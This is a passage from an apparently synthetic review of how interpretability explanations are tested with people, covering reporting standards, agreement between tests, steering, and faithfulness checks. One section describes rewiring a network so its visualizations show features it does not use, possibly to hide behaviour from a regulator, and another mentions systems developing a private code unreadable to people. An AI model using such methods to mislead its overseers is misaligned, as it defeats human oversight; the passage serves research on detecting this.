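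People can find a strategy that the instructions don't mention, as some of Borowski and colleagues' participants did when they ruled out the wrong query. They may also use one that the instructions forbid, if Dinu and colleagues are right about the displayed error. Researchers can ask participants afterwards how they chose, but people can't always describe what they did. It is more reliable to include trials on which the unwanted strategy gives the wrong answer. In the Airbnb experiment, these would be trials on which the less accurate model has the smaller displayed error.

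### What a study needs to report

To repeat a test, other researchers need the actual screens, including the layout and colours. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that the position of the text, its colour and the choice between rules and paragraphs all affected speed and accuracy. They then used the version with the highest accuracy and satisfaction. This is sensible, but it means the main results show how people perform with an unusually good display. Researchers should also report which other versions they tried and how people scored on them.

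The report should also include the full instructions, the practice questions, any time limit, how participants were paid and when they received feedback. It should state how many people the researchers excluded and why. Lage and colleagues kept 41% of recruits in their analysis, and the resulting scores may not apply to the other 59%.

The questions matter as much as the display. Dinu and colleagues found that differences in difficulty between their ten trials were larger than almost every other effect they estimated, including most effects of explanation type. Another ten trials could have produced quite different scores, so researchers should publish every question and the rule they used to select it. Dinu and colleagues also put a working copy of their experiment online so others can see what participants saw.

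Finally, researchers should publish each participant's answers and the order of the trials, so that others can calculate d′, look for learning and correct mistakes in the report. For example, according to the text of Lage and colleagues' paper, longer rules significantly slowed people down only in the version about meals, but the table of results shows a significant effect only in the version about medicines. Readers could settle which is right if they had the individual answers.

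## Whether the tests agree with one another and with practical tasks

If all these tests measured how well people understand an explanation, they would rank the same explanations in roughly the same order. A few studies have checked this by giving people more than one test on the same material, and some have added a practical task, such as making a decision with a model's advice.

### Two tests of one simulation

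*Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (Hoernle, Gal and colleagues, 2019) compared two tests on recordings from Connected Worlds, a museum exhibit in New York where students move foam logs to steer water between four habitats. A model divided each eight-minute recording into periods in which the water flowed in a stable pattern. One setting controlled how strongly the model was biased against starting a new period. The researchers tried ten values of this setting, from 1 to 700, and a division into random periods.

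The tests called "forward simulation" and "binary forced choice", after Doshi-Velez and Kim, were really an odd-one-out test and a two-choice test. In the odd-one-out test, people saw four images from one period and an intruder from the period just before or after. In the two-choice test, they saw a single image and chose which of two neighbouring periods it came from, with four images representing each period. About 240 people took part, and different people took each test.

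The best scores were almost the same, 83% on the odd-one-out test (at a setting of 200) and 82% on the two-choice test (at 100). After Hoernle and colleagues adjusted the scores for differences between participants, recordings and question order, two-choice scores peaked clearly at settings of 100 to 150, while odd-one-out scores varied more and had no clear peak. The researchers therefore recommend the two-choice test.

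They suggest two reasons for the difference. The odd-one-out test has five options, which leaves more room for error, and it represents the intruder's period with one image instead of four. The number of options is a weak explanation, because answers that are right 80% of the time vary equally from person to person with two options or five. The number of images is more plausible, since a single image may be untypical of its period. A two-choice test with one image per period would show how much the number of images matters.

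The random periods point to a third reason. They scored 53% on both tests, which is close to chance with two options but far above the 20% expected from guessing among five. Water keeps moving during a recording, so an image from a neighbouring period often looks different even when the boundary between the periods is meaningless. The two-choice test was less open to this problem because its single image came from close to the boundary. It therefore tested whether the model had placed the boundary sensibly, which was what the researchers wanted to know.

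A clear peak makes it easier to choose a model, but the peak may be in the wrong place. The study also used only two recordings. Still, the tests disagreed less with each other than with the usual statistical criteria, which favoured a setting of 5.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues found that people could pass the two-choice test partly by elimination, so they replaced it with two tasks that have no options to eliminate. They compared six vision models. Two were *supervised* models, trained on labelled photographs. Four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were *foundation models*, which developers train on large general collections and reuse for many purposes. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

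In the clicking task, people click where they expect a feature in a new photograph, and a heatmap of that photograph determines the score. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the one clicked, and m the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score s is

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. If the average value lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and a click at the 35th scores 0.25.

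However, a person who clicks at random scores 0.75 − 0.5m on average, because a random click is equally likely to land at any percentile. This equals 0.5 only if the average value is also the median. When a feature occupies a small part of the photograph, a few pixels with very high values pull the average up. If m is 0.8, random clicks average only 0.35. Models with compact features therefore have a lower true chance level than models with spread-out ones.

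In the description task, people also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A description's *plausibility* is its similarity to the crops from the example photographs, as measured by CLIP, a program that compares text and images by meaning. Descriptions paired with images of unrelated features would score about 0.19 on plausibility. *Agreement* is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

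| Model | Clicking (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, standard size | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The standard-size supervised model beat all four foundation models, which are of similar size, on clicking, plausibility and agreement. These three measures correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.84. Colin and colleagues conclude that the measures reflect a stable property of the models, and that either task might be enough in future.

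That conclusion is premature with only six models, because the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.09 to 0.98. The correlations also compare averages for whole models, so they don't show that the tasks agree about individual features. The paper gives examples of features that people could locate but not describe, and of the reverse.

Confidence predicted the other scores poorly. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicking and agreement and second to last on plausibility. A study that measured only confidence would have ranked DINOv2 as the easiest model to understand.

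### Does clicking have its own shortcut?

Someone who doesn't understand a feature can often still succeed by clicking on the main object in the photograph, because the researchers selected features that were important to a model's classification of the image, and such features tend to lie on the object. The instructions warned participants that the feature was not necessarily about the main object, but those with no better idea could still click there.

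The shortcut could also affect the comparison between models. If one model's features lie on the main object more often than another's, people who always click on the object will make the first model look easier to understand. Colin and colleagues report no control condition without explanations for either task, so nobody knows how large this effect is. Swapping explanations between features, as suggested earlier for tests on latents, would measure it.

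Participants can take a similar shortcut when describing a feature by naming the object, and the small crops only partly prevent this. For one feature, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290 with crops and "stingray" scored 0.261, while the two tied with whole photographs. But 0.261 is still higher than the typical score for DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP. A participant who always clicked on the main object and named it could do fairly well on both tasks, and their scores would correlate even if they understood nothing about the features.

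The clicking scores also depend on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, the standard-size supervised model stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The small supervised model fell from second to fourth.

### Believing a prediction and identifying it

Two tests can give different results because they involve different tasks. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) gave 950 crowdworkers several tasks on four methods of explaining image classifiers. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree show *prototypes*, patches of training photographs that the model compares with parts of the photograph it is classifying. Most tasks used photographs of birds from 200 species, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

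In the *agreement task*, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the *distinction task*, they saw explanations of four possible predictions for the same photograph and tried to pick the correct prediction. The last column of the table covers photographs that the model had classified correctly, where guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct prediction picked from four |
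|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, since people who see an explanation tend to accept the prediction it supports. The study can't show how much of this belief the explanations caused, because no group saw predictions without explanations. Such a group might have accepted just as many predictions, since some people may assume that a computer is usually right. The researchers left it out because, with the species names hidden, its members would have had nothing to judge by. But for that reason, their answers would have been a good measure of how much people trust a computer by default.

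The two tasks also ranked the methods differently. In the agreement task, people using Grad-CAM believed correct predictions only 5 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 18 points for BagNet and 20 for ProtoPNet. In the distinction task, Grad-CAM came first by almost 17 points. Each study had only 50 participants, so the gaps in the agreement task are rough, but nothing in them suggested that Grad-CAM would come first in the distinction task. This is likely because a heatmap covering a bird looks reasonable on its own, and people notice that it is weak or misplaced only when they see it next to three others.

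In a third task, participants looked at the same four Grad-CAM explanations and picked the prediction they thought the model had made, whether or not it was correct. On photographs the model had misclassified, they identified its prediction 53.6% of the time but found the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Grad-CAM therefore helped people tell what the model had decided but not whether to trust the decision, a failure that a study using only forward simulation would have missed.

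BagNet always predicts the class with the most strongly coloured heatmap. Surprisingly, people still identified its prediction only about half the time when that prediction was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. The heatmaps for the four options probably looked too similar.

Participants also rated their understanding of the method, averaging 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores. Baer and colleagues likewise found that self-ratings were a poor indicator of who had understood.

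### Preference choices and ratings

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested preference and prediction on the same prototype methods. In one task, crowdworkers saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the one that better marked an identifying part of a bird, car or animal. In another, they chose which of two prototypes looked more like the part of the photograph the model had matched it with. In the last task, they saw the ten prototypes that had contributed most to the model's decision, each labelled with a class number and a confidence level, and predicted that decision.

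| Method | Prototype preferred | Match preferred | Decision predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73% | 72% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 47% | 48% | 49% |
| SPARROW | 39% | 44% | 85% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38% | 46% | 90% |

TesNet did well on every test. People preferred ProtoPool's prototypes to SPARROW's, but were far worse at predicting ProtoPool's decisions than SPARROW's. Each ProtoPool prototype belongs to several classes, so people could like the individual pictures without being able to tell which class they supported. The prediction score may overstate how well people can predict ProtoPool's decisions, because Davoodi and colleagues tested only photographs for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. For birds, this was true of just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions.

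Participants may have scored well on the prediction task with the other methods without understanding the explanations. If seven of the ten prototypes carry the number 4, a participant can answer "4" without looking at the pictures. ProtoPNet scored 96% in this task but 54.5% in the distinction task of *HIVE*, which showed its prototypes without their scores, although the right answer in both tasks was the model's own prediction. The two studies differ in other ways too, including the photographs, but a score that changes this much with the display doesn't depend on ProtoPNet alone.

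Even two ways of asking for an opinion can give different results. In *HiBRIDGE*, people showed a clear preference for hierarchical explanations of a robot's behaviour over flat ones only when they saw both versions side by side. They then favoured the hierarchical version for 2.60 of four video clips on average and the flat one for 1.50 (an answer of "both" counted towards each). In separate ratings, the averages were 3.59 and 3.34, a difference that could be due to chance. A direct comparison can detect a small preference that ratings miss, partly because the result doesn't depend on whether a person tends to give everything a 3 or a 5.

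Ratings can't agree with another test unless the raters agree with one another. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), 216 people rated explanations of recommendations, and their agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Rankings can be just as inconsistent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people preferred a new method's explanations on average, but their agreement about which ones were most helpful was below 0.08, on a scale up to 1.

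Disagreement of this kind limits how strongly two measures can correlate. If the reliability of each measure is the correlation it would have with a repeat of itself, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A weak correlation between ratings and performance may mean that the two measure different things, or only that too few people rated each explanation. If one person's rating has a reliability of 0.11 and the other test is perfectly reliable, their correlation will be only about 0.33, even if both measure exactly the same thing. Averaging 20 people's ratings raises it to about 0.84.

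### Predicting the model and making decisions

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether forward simulation predicts how well people do when they use a model's advice. In the prediction task, 183 people saw 24 plates of food and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge that fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In the decision task, other people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the plates.

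Each participant saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
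| Deciding: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People preferred to see similar plates when predicting the AI's answers, but preferred ingredient lists when making decisions. The prediction scores also didn't show whether similar plates would help people catch the AI's mistakes. They might help in cases like the one where the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, because a row of pictures of fries makes that error easy to see.

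Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. Participants found ingredient lists more demanding in the prediction task, where they had to study the explanations. In the decision task, they could skip the explanation and follow the recommendation. The researchers suspect that participants did so more often with ingredient lists, and that they may have considered an AI more competent if it required more thought.

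The tied scores on the prediction task are less informative because participants could have done well without using the explanations. They saw the true fat content of every plate, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so always giving the true answer would have matched the AI on about 75% of the plates. Participants matched it on only 64%, so they seem to have used neither the explanations nor the fat content very well. A better prediction task might have detected the difference between the two kinds of explanation.

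The results of the two tasks partly agreed. Neither task showed a significant difference in overall accuracy between the explanations, and the difference in the decision task appeared only when the AI was wrong. The explanation that people preferred in the prediction task was the one that helped them catch mistakes in the decision task, but the preference itself clearly did not carry over. The researchers obtained the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

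Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while making the decisions. Eight preferred explanations that showed similar plates, as in the prediction task. If 37% of people had this preference, as in the online decision task, a group of 11 would include eight or more of them only about 2% of the time. They suspect that talking made participants study the explanations more closely, although graduate students may also differ from crowdworkers. If they are right, asking people to explain their choices during a test may change those choices.

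Explanations did improve decisions in this experiment. People were right 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with the AI's recommendations alone and 46% without the AI. Even with explanations, they did no better than the 75% they would have reached by following the AI every time. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) notes that most studies find little evidence that explanations improve decisions.

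In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI more when it gave explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI with persuasive explanations than with neutral explanations or none. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar problem when they used language models as readers. Written explanations of energy forecasts made these models worse at noticing forecasts based on abnormal data, even though explanations of this kind had scored over 4 out of 5 for quality in earlier research.

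People can also undervalue explanations that help them. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate.

Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), people navigated partly hidden maps using explanations that a computer model had sorted into bad, medium and good. People rated the better explanations as more helpful and took shorter routes when using them. These explanations were about the map, not an AI model. People could probably judge them well because they knew they needed to find their way, whereas someone reading an explanation of a neural network may not know what they will need it for.

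### Interpretable latents and steering

Engineers also use SAE latents to *steer* language models, strengthening a latent while the model writes to change the text. For example, strengthening a latent for cake should make the model write about cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models to test whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering.

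A language model, not people, judged interpretability, by the usual method of predicting activations from written descriptions. Another automated judge gave the steered text 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and reading fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A text's overall score is 0 if it gets no points on one of the three criteria, so a fluent answer that never mentions cake scores 0. The average overall score for each language model was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2.

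Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, was 0.30 between the SAEs' rankings on interpretability and on steering (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). So if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the two rankings were unrelated. The link was strongest among SAEs with about 50 latents active at a time (0.54) and disappeared among those with 500 or more.

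Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed how confident the model was about its next word, which roughly doubled the steering scores. Interpretability did not predict which SAEs would improve most (tau of −0.07), and they concluded that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the best steering latents. But they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's original score, and a low score is easier to double. The more interpretable SAEs tended to have higher original scores, which would push the correlation down. Comparing interpretability with the final steering scores would have been a more direct test.

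A weak link between interpretability and steering is unsurprising, because interpretability tests concern which inputs activate a latent, while steering depends on how the latent affects the output. A latent may activate reliably on passages about cake and still have little influence on what the model writes next. An engineer choosing latents for steering would do better to test steering directly.

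### What agreement would establish

Clicking and describing are very different tasks, so when they rank explanations in the same order, the ranking is less likely to come from a quirk of either one. But their agreement is not evidence that an explanation is true, because both tasks used the same explanations and the researchers scored both with the same type of heatmap. If a heatmap marked the wrong part of a photograph, people would click on that part and describe it, and both scores could still be high.

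Agreement between the tests is more convincing if their scores do not also correlate with something that should be irrelevant. For example, a researcher could give people an odd-one-out test, a two-choice test and a description task on the same 200 features, and also measure how much of each photograph the main object fills. If scores on the three tests correlated with one another but not with object size, the agreement probably wouldn't be due to people looking at the main object in all three. With 200 features instead of six models, the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 would run from about 0.74 to 0.84.

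Two tests can disagree even when neither is faulty. The tasks in *HIVE* gave different results for Grad-CAM because telling what a model has decided is a different skill from telling whether it is right. A loan applicant who wants to know what the bank's model will do needs the first skill, and a bank employee who checks its decisions needs the second. Averaging the two scores would hide the difference.

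A quick test can replace a practical task only if the two rank explanations similarly, and researchers have to check this separately for each task. For the animal shelter's camera, they could give explanations with high two-choice scores to some engineers and explanations with low scores to others, then time how long each engineer takes to work out why the count is too low at night.

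## Whether an understandable explanation is true of the model

An explanation can be easy to understand but wrong about the model. To find out whether a test detects such explanations, researchers need cases in which they already know whether the explanation is correct. Baer and colleagues shifted heatmaps by known amounts to create such cases. Other researchers have rewired a network so that its explanations are false, or replaced a trained network with a random one.

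### A network rewired to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered GoogLeNet so that a unit's synthetic image shows something the unit doesn't respond to in photographs. Three of the researchers had also worked on Borowski and colleagues' two-choice test.

One altered unit responds to photographs of feathers, but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. The unit receives signals from an ordinary feather unit, an ordinary doughnut unit and a small added network that detects whether the input is a photograph. The detector blocks the doughnut signal when the input is a photograph, so the altered unit copies the feather unit. When the input is a synthetic image, the detector blocks the feather signal. Synthetic images never look much like photographs, so they are easy to tell apart, and the detector was right 99.49% of the time. When the researchers altered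 every unit in the last layer, GoogLeNet's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method relies on synthetic images activating units far more strongly than photographs do, and needs no detector. The researchers added units to ResNet-50 that stay inactive for photographs but respond to these extreme activations. All 512 units in one layer then had almost the same synthetic image, and the model's accuracy did not change.

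Geirhos and colleagues didn't test people on these images, but some human tests would fail to detect the deception. People would rate the doughnut image as clear, and they would all describe it as a doughnut. Borowski and colleagues' test would probably detect the deception because its queries are photographs. Someone looking for a doughnut would have little reason to choose the feather, and would score close to chance.

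Most developers have no reason to rewire a network like this, although a company might do so to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, so they could compare how the other layers responded to synthetic images and photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the network, the two kinds of image produced activity about as different as photographs of two unrelated classes did. The activity became more similar only in the last third.

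The researchers conclude that synthetic images don't explain how networks process photographs. This is a fair conclusion about the steps between the pixels and the last layer, but a synthetic image can still show people what a unit responds to. Someone who sees a cartoon cat can correctly infer that a unit responds to cats, even if the network processes cartoons and photographs differently.

### What the two extremes leave open

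Geirhos and colleagues also asked when such images could be trusted in principle. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image x into an activation. Suppose a perfect method finds the image with the highest activation and the image with the lowest, and reports both values. A person could ignore the images and always predict the value halfway between the two. The error would then never exceed

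(f_max − f_min) / 2

The researchers proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the two images guarantees a smaller maximum error. The images don't even guarantee that a person can tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

The images that activate a unit most and least may not show which feature it responds to. Suppose images have only two pixels, and a unit's activation is highest when the left pixel is white and the right one black, and lowest when the colours are swapped. The unit might respond to white on the left or to black on the right. Those two images fit both kinds of unit, but if both pixels are white, the first kind is at its maximum and the second at its minimum. Anyone who predicts from the two extreme images alone must give the same answer for both kinds, and will be wrong about one.

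Exact predictions are guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input. If a person knows that the activation changes slowly enough as the image changes, they can at least use the extremes to tell which end a new image is closer to.

This result seems to conflict with the human scores, since people given synthetic images in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues answer that a person's way of reading the images can happen to suit a particular unit. But for every function on which a person scores above chance, the same family contains another with the same extreme images on which that person would score below chance. Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which kind of function a person is looking at.

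The proof covers every function a network could compute, but training may rarely produce the misleading ones. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. The human scores are some evidence, because 82% suggests that people read more of GoogLeNet's units correctly than incorrectly, at least when the queries are extreme. The proof is a reason not to assume that this holds for other models or less extreme queries.

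Using photographs as references doesn't avoid the problem. Two units can share their ten most activating photographs and respond differently to all the others.

### Explanations of random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE latents score well only if the model has learned something. The researchers trained SAEs on the activity of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the activity of versions of those models with random parameters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. It then did the fuzzing test that Chen later examined, judging whether marked tokens fitted each description.

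In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored lower. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared. Scores fell almost to chance, so Llama was not just accepting any description.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for other methods of explanation. The title refers to a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and, using a standard analysis, found apparent responses to human emotions.

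Descriptions of latents in a random language model may still be true. A random network receives the same input each time a word appears, so an SAE can find a latent that responds to "Tuesday". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, latents tended to respond to one token or a few. "The word Tuesday" is an accurate description of such a latent, and anyone can understand it, but it is no evidence that the model has learned anything about days of the week. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores can't show that SAEs succeed on trained models, not that SAEs fail on them.

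Language models were the only judges in this experiment. A human replication could use Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, mixing latents from trained and random models without telling participants which were which. People might do just as well on the random models, because the odd one out is easy to spot when the same word is highlighted in the other four passages. The problem would then be the test itself rather than the use of a language model as judge. If people did worse on the random models, Llama's scores would be a poor substitute for human scores. The researchers would need roughly 1,500 independent answers for each kind of model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 65% to 60%.

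Participants could also describe the latents in their own words, which might reveal a difference that the scores don't show. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* found such a difference in a vision model. Before training, simple properties such as colour predicted the activity of its units well, but after training, class labels were better predictors.

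*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead, forcing each latent's direction in the model's internal activity to stay near its random starting point. GPT-4o-mini then wrote descriptions of the latents and used them to predict which passages would activate each one. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE of the same type.

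This comparison makes the test look worse than it is. Each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, and the part of the SAE that determines which inputs activate a latent was still trained. When the researchers froze that part at random values instead, the share of latents scoring above 70% fell to about 30%. This second comparison is more relevant because the descriptions concern which inputs activate a latent.

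Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones. Nobody can make this check on a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

### Descriptions that fit only the strongest activations

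A description can also fit a unit's strongest activations but not the rest. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports an example from BERT, an older language model. In one collection of text, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested that it responds to song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the ones that most activated it had nothing to do with song titles. Many other neurons also showed a clear pattern in each collection that did not hold in another. People who saw only one collection could therefore agree confidently on a wrong description.

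The single most activating input can be even less typical. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input might produce a plain grey square, because grey is the average of the static.

Many human tests of descriptions can't detect such errors. Raters see the images that activate a unit most and judge how well a description fits them. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves out weaker activations and doesn't check whether everything that fits the description activates the unit. "Animals" would pass as a description of the snout unit, because all the images that activate it most show animals.

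Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the described concept across a whole collection of photographs. Suppose the snout unit's activation is 1 for the 10% of photographs that show a dog's snout and 0 for the others. "Dog snouts" then has a correlation of 1. If 40% of the photographs show animals, "animals" has a correlation of only 0.41.

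To calculate this exactly, people would have to check every photograph for the concept, which would cost about $600 per description with three raters. A small random sample would often contain no examples of a rare concept. The researchers therefore favoured photographs that activated the unit strongly and in which SigLIP, a program that matches images with text, detected the concept. They then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven selection. This cut the cost about 30-fold.

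The other difficulty was that crowdworkers made mistakes, about 13% of the time in a trial run. If a concept appears in 1% of photographs, that error rate produces about 15 false reports for every true one. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the concept was to be present, given the raters' answers. If two raters both report a concept this rare, the probability that it is present is still only 31%. The best version of this method, which also used SigLIP's output, reduced the number of ratings needed about fivefold. The whole study cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

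It covered 100 randomly chosen units from each of two image classifiers. Five methods each supplied a description of every unit, and two crowdworkers checked 90 photographs per description. The table shows the average correlations without SigLIP's judgement of the photographs.

| Method | How it finds a description | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the whole range of activations | 0.18 | 0.15 |
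| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model works from the strongest images | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches units to concepts with the program CLIP | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Picks the class label that best separates high from low activations | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | A language model runs its own tests, including on edited images | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations came first because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. They suspect that the methods based on language models did worse partly because they describe the strongest images too specifically. The evidence for this is thin. INVERT also takes weak activations into account but did no better overall than the methods based on language models. The averages have standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02, so the gap between first and second place could be due to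 chance on either classifier. The lead was larger when the calculation included SigLIP's outputs, but Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find its descriptions, which may have helped it.

The low scores are more informative than the ranking. A correlation of 0.18 means the description accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rating errors explain some of the shortfall, and a concept that is either present or absent can't fully match an activation that varies by degrees. Units with several features also need longer descriptions. In an automated version of the test on ResNet-50, one form of Linear Explanations scored 0.18 with a single concept and 0.29 with about four. But the low scores are also consistent with the drop in people's two-choice scores on less extreme photographs.

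### Changing one thing at a time

A correlation over all photographs still can't separate a snout from the ears that usually appear with it. To separate them, a researcher has to change one and leave the other alone. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this with pairs of bird pictures that differed in one property, such as whether the breast was plain or spotted. They used existing human labels to match latents with properties, then checked whether the matched latents switched on when the property was added and off when it was removed.

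An SAE that had never been trained scored near zero on this test, whereas a common measure of whether latents have a single meaning hardly differed between trained and untrained SAEs. For one type of SAE, larger versions matched the labels for the bird photographs better but responded less reliably to the edits. Some latents had probably matched a property only because they responded to something that tended to appear with it.

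### Whether truth is a separate question

Researchers who test understanding can reply that they weren't trying to measure whether an explanation is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, likewise separate how convincing an explanation is from how faithful it is to the model. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation.

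In their view, even an improvement in users' performance on a practical task is not evidence that the explanations are faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights did not show the model's reasons.

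An explanation can also preserve information about the model without being understandable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one part turns a model's internal activity into text and another reconstructs the activity from that text. The two parts could develop a private code that preserves the information perfectly but is unreadable to people.

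If understandability and faithfulness are separate properties, a test of understanding isn't invalid just because it doesn't measure faithfulness, just as a study of whether patients can follow a leaflet doesn't have to test the medicine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point, and exempts studies of what people understand from its call for comparisons with random networks.

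When a paper's conclusion is about people, its explanations don't have to be true of a model. Lage and colleagues tested readers on rules about aliens that didn't describe a neural network, so their finding that new concepts slow readers down doesn't depend on how any model works.

A paper can't use people's understanding of an explanation as evidence about the model. Korznikov and colleagues observe that researchers have taken interpretable latents as proof that an SAE has found the model's real features. A score that is nearly as high for a random network can't support that conclusion. The mistake could also do harm outside research. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether someone will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation. The judge would understand the explanation and might rely on it.

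The reply is also weaker for two-choice tests and forward simulation, because their scores depend partly on whether the explanation is faithful for the queries used. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list forward simulation among the ways researchers have measured faithfulness. Researchers who report such a score as evidence about a unit should therefore state which inputs the score covers, and can't dismiss failures on other inputs as irrelevant.

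It should also specify which kind of faithfulness is meant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the word leaves important choices open, and applies this to the notices US banks send to explain why they rejected an applicant. A notice could correctly list the facts that counted most against someone without showing which change would have led to approval.

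To check whether a score reflects what a model has learned, a researcher can repeat the test on random versions of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates that 20 versions are enough for the usual 5% threshold. If training made no difference, the real network would beat all 20 only about once in 21 times. Researchers using human judges would have to run the test on all 21 networks, so they might have to test fewer units or settle for a single random network.
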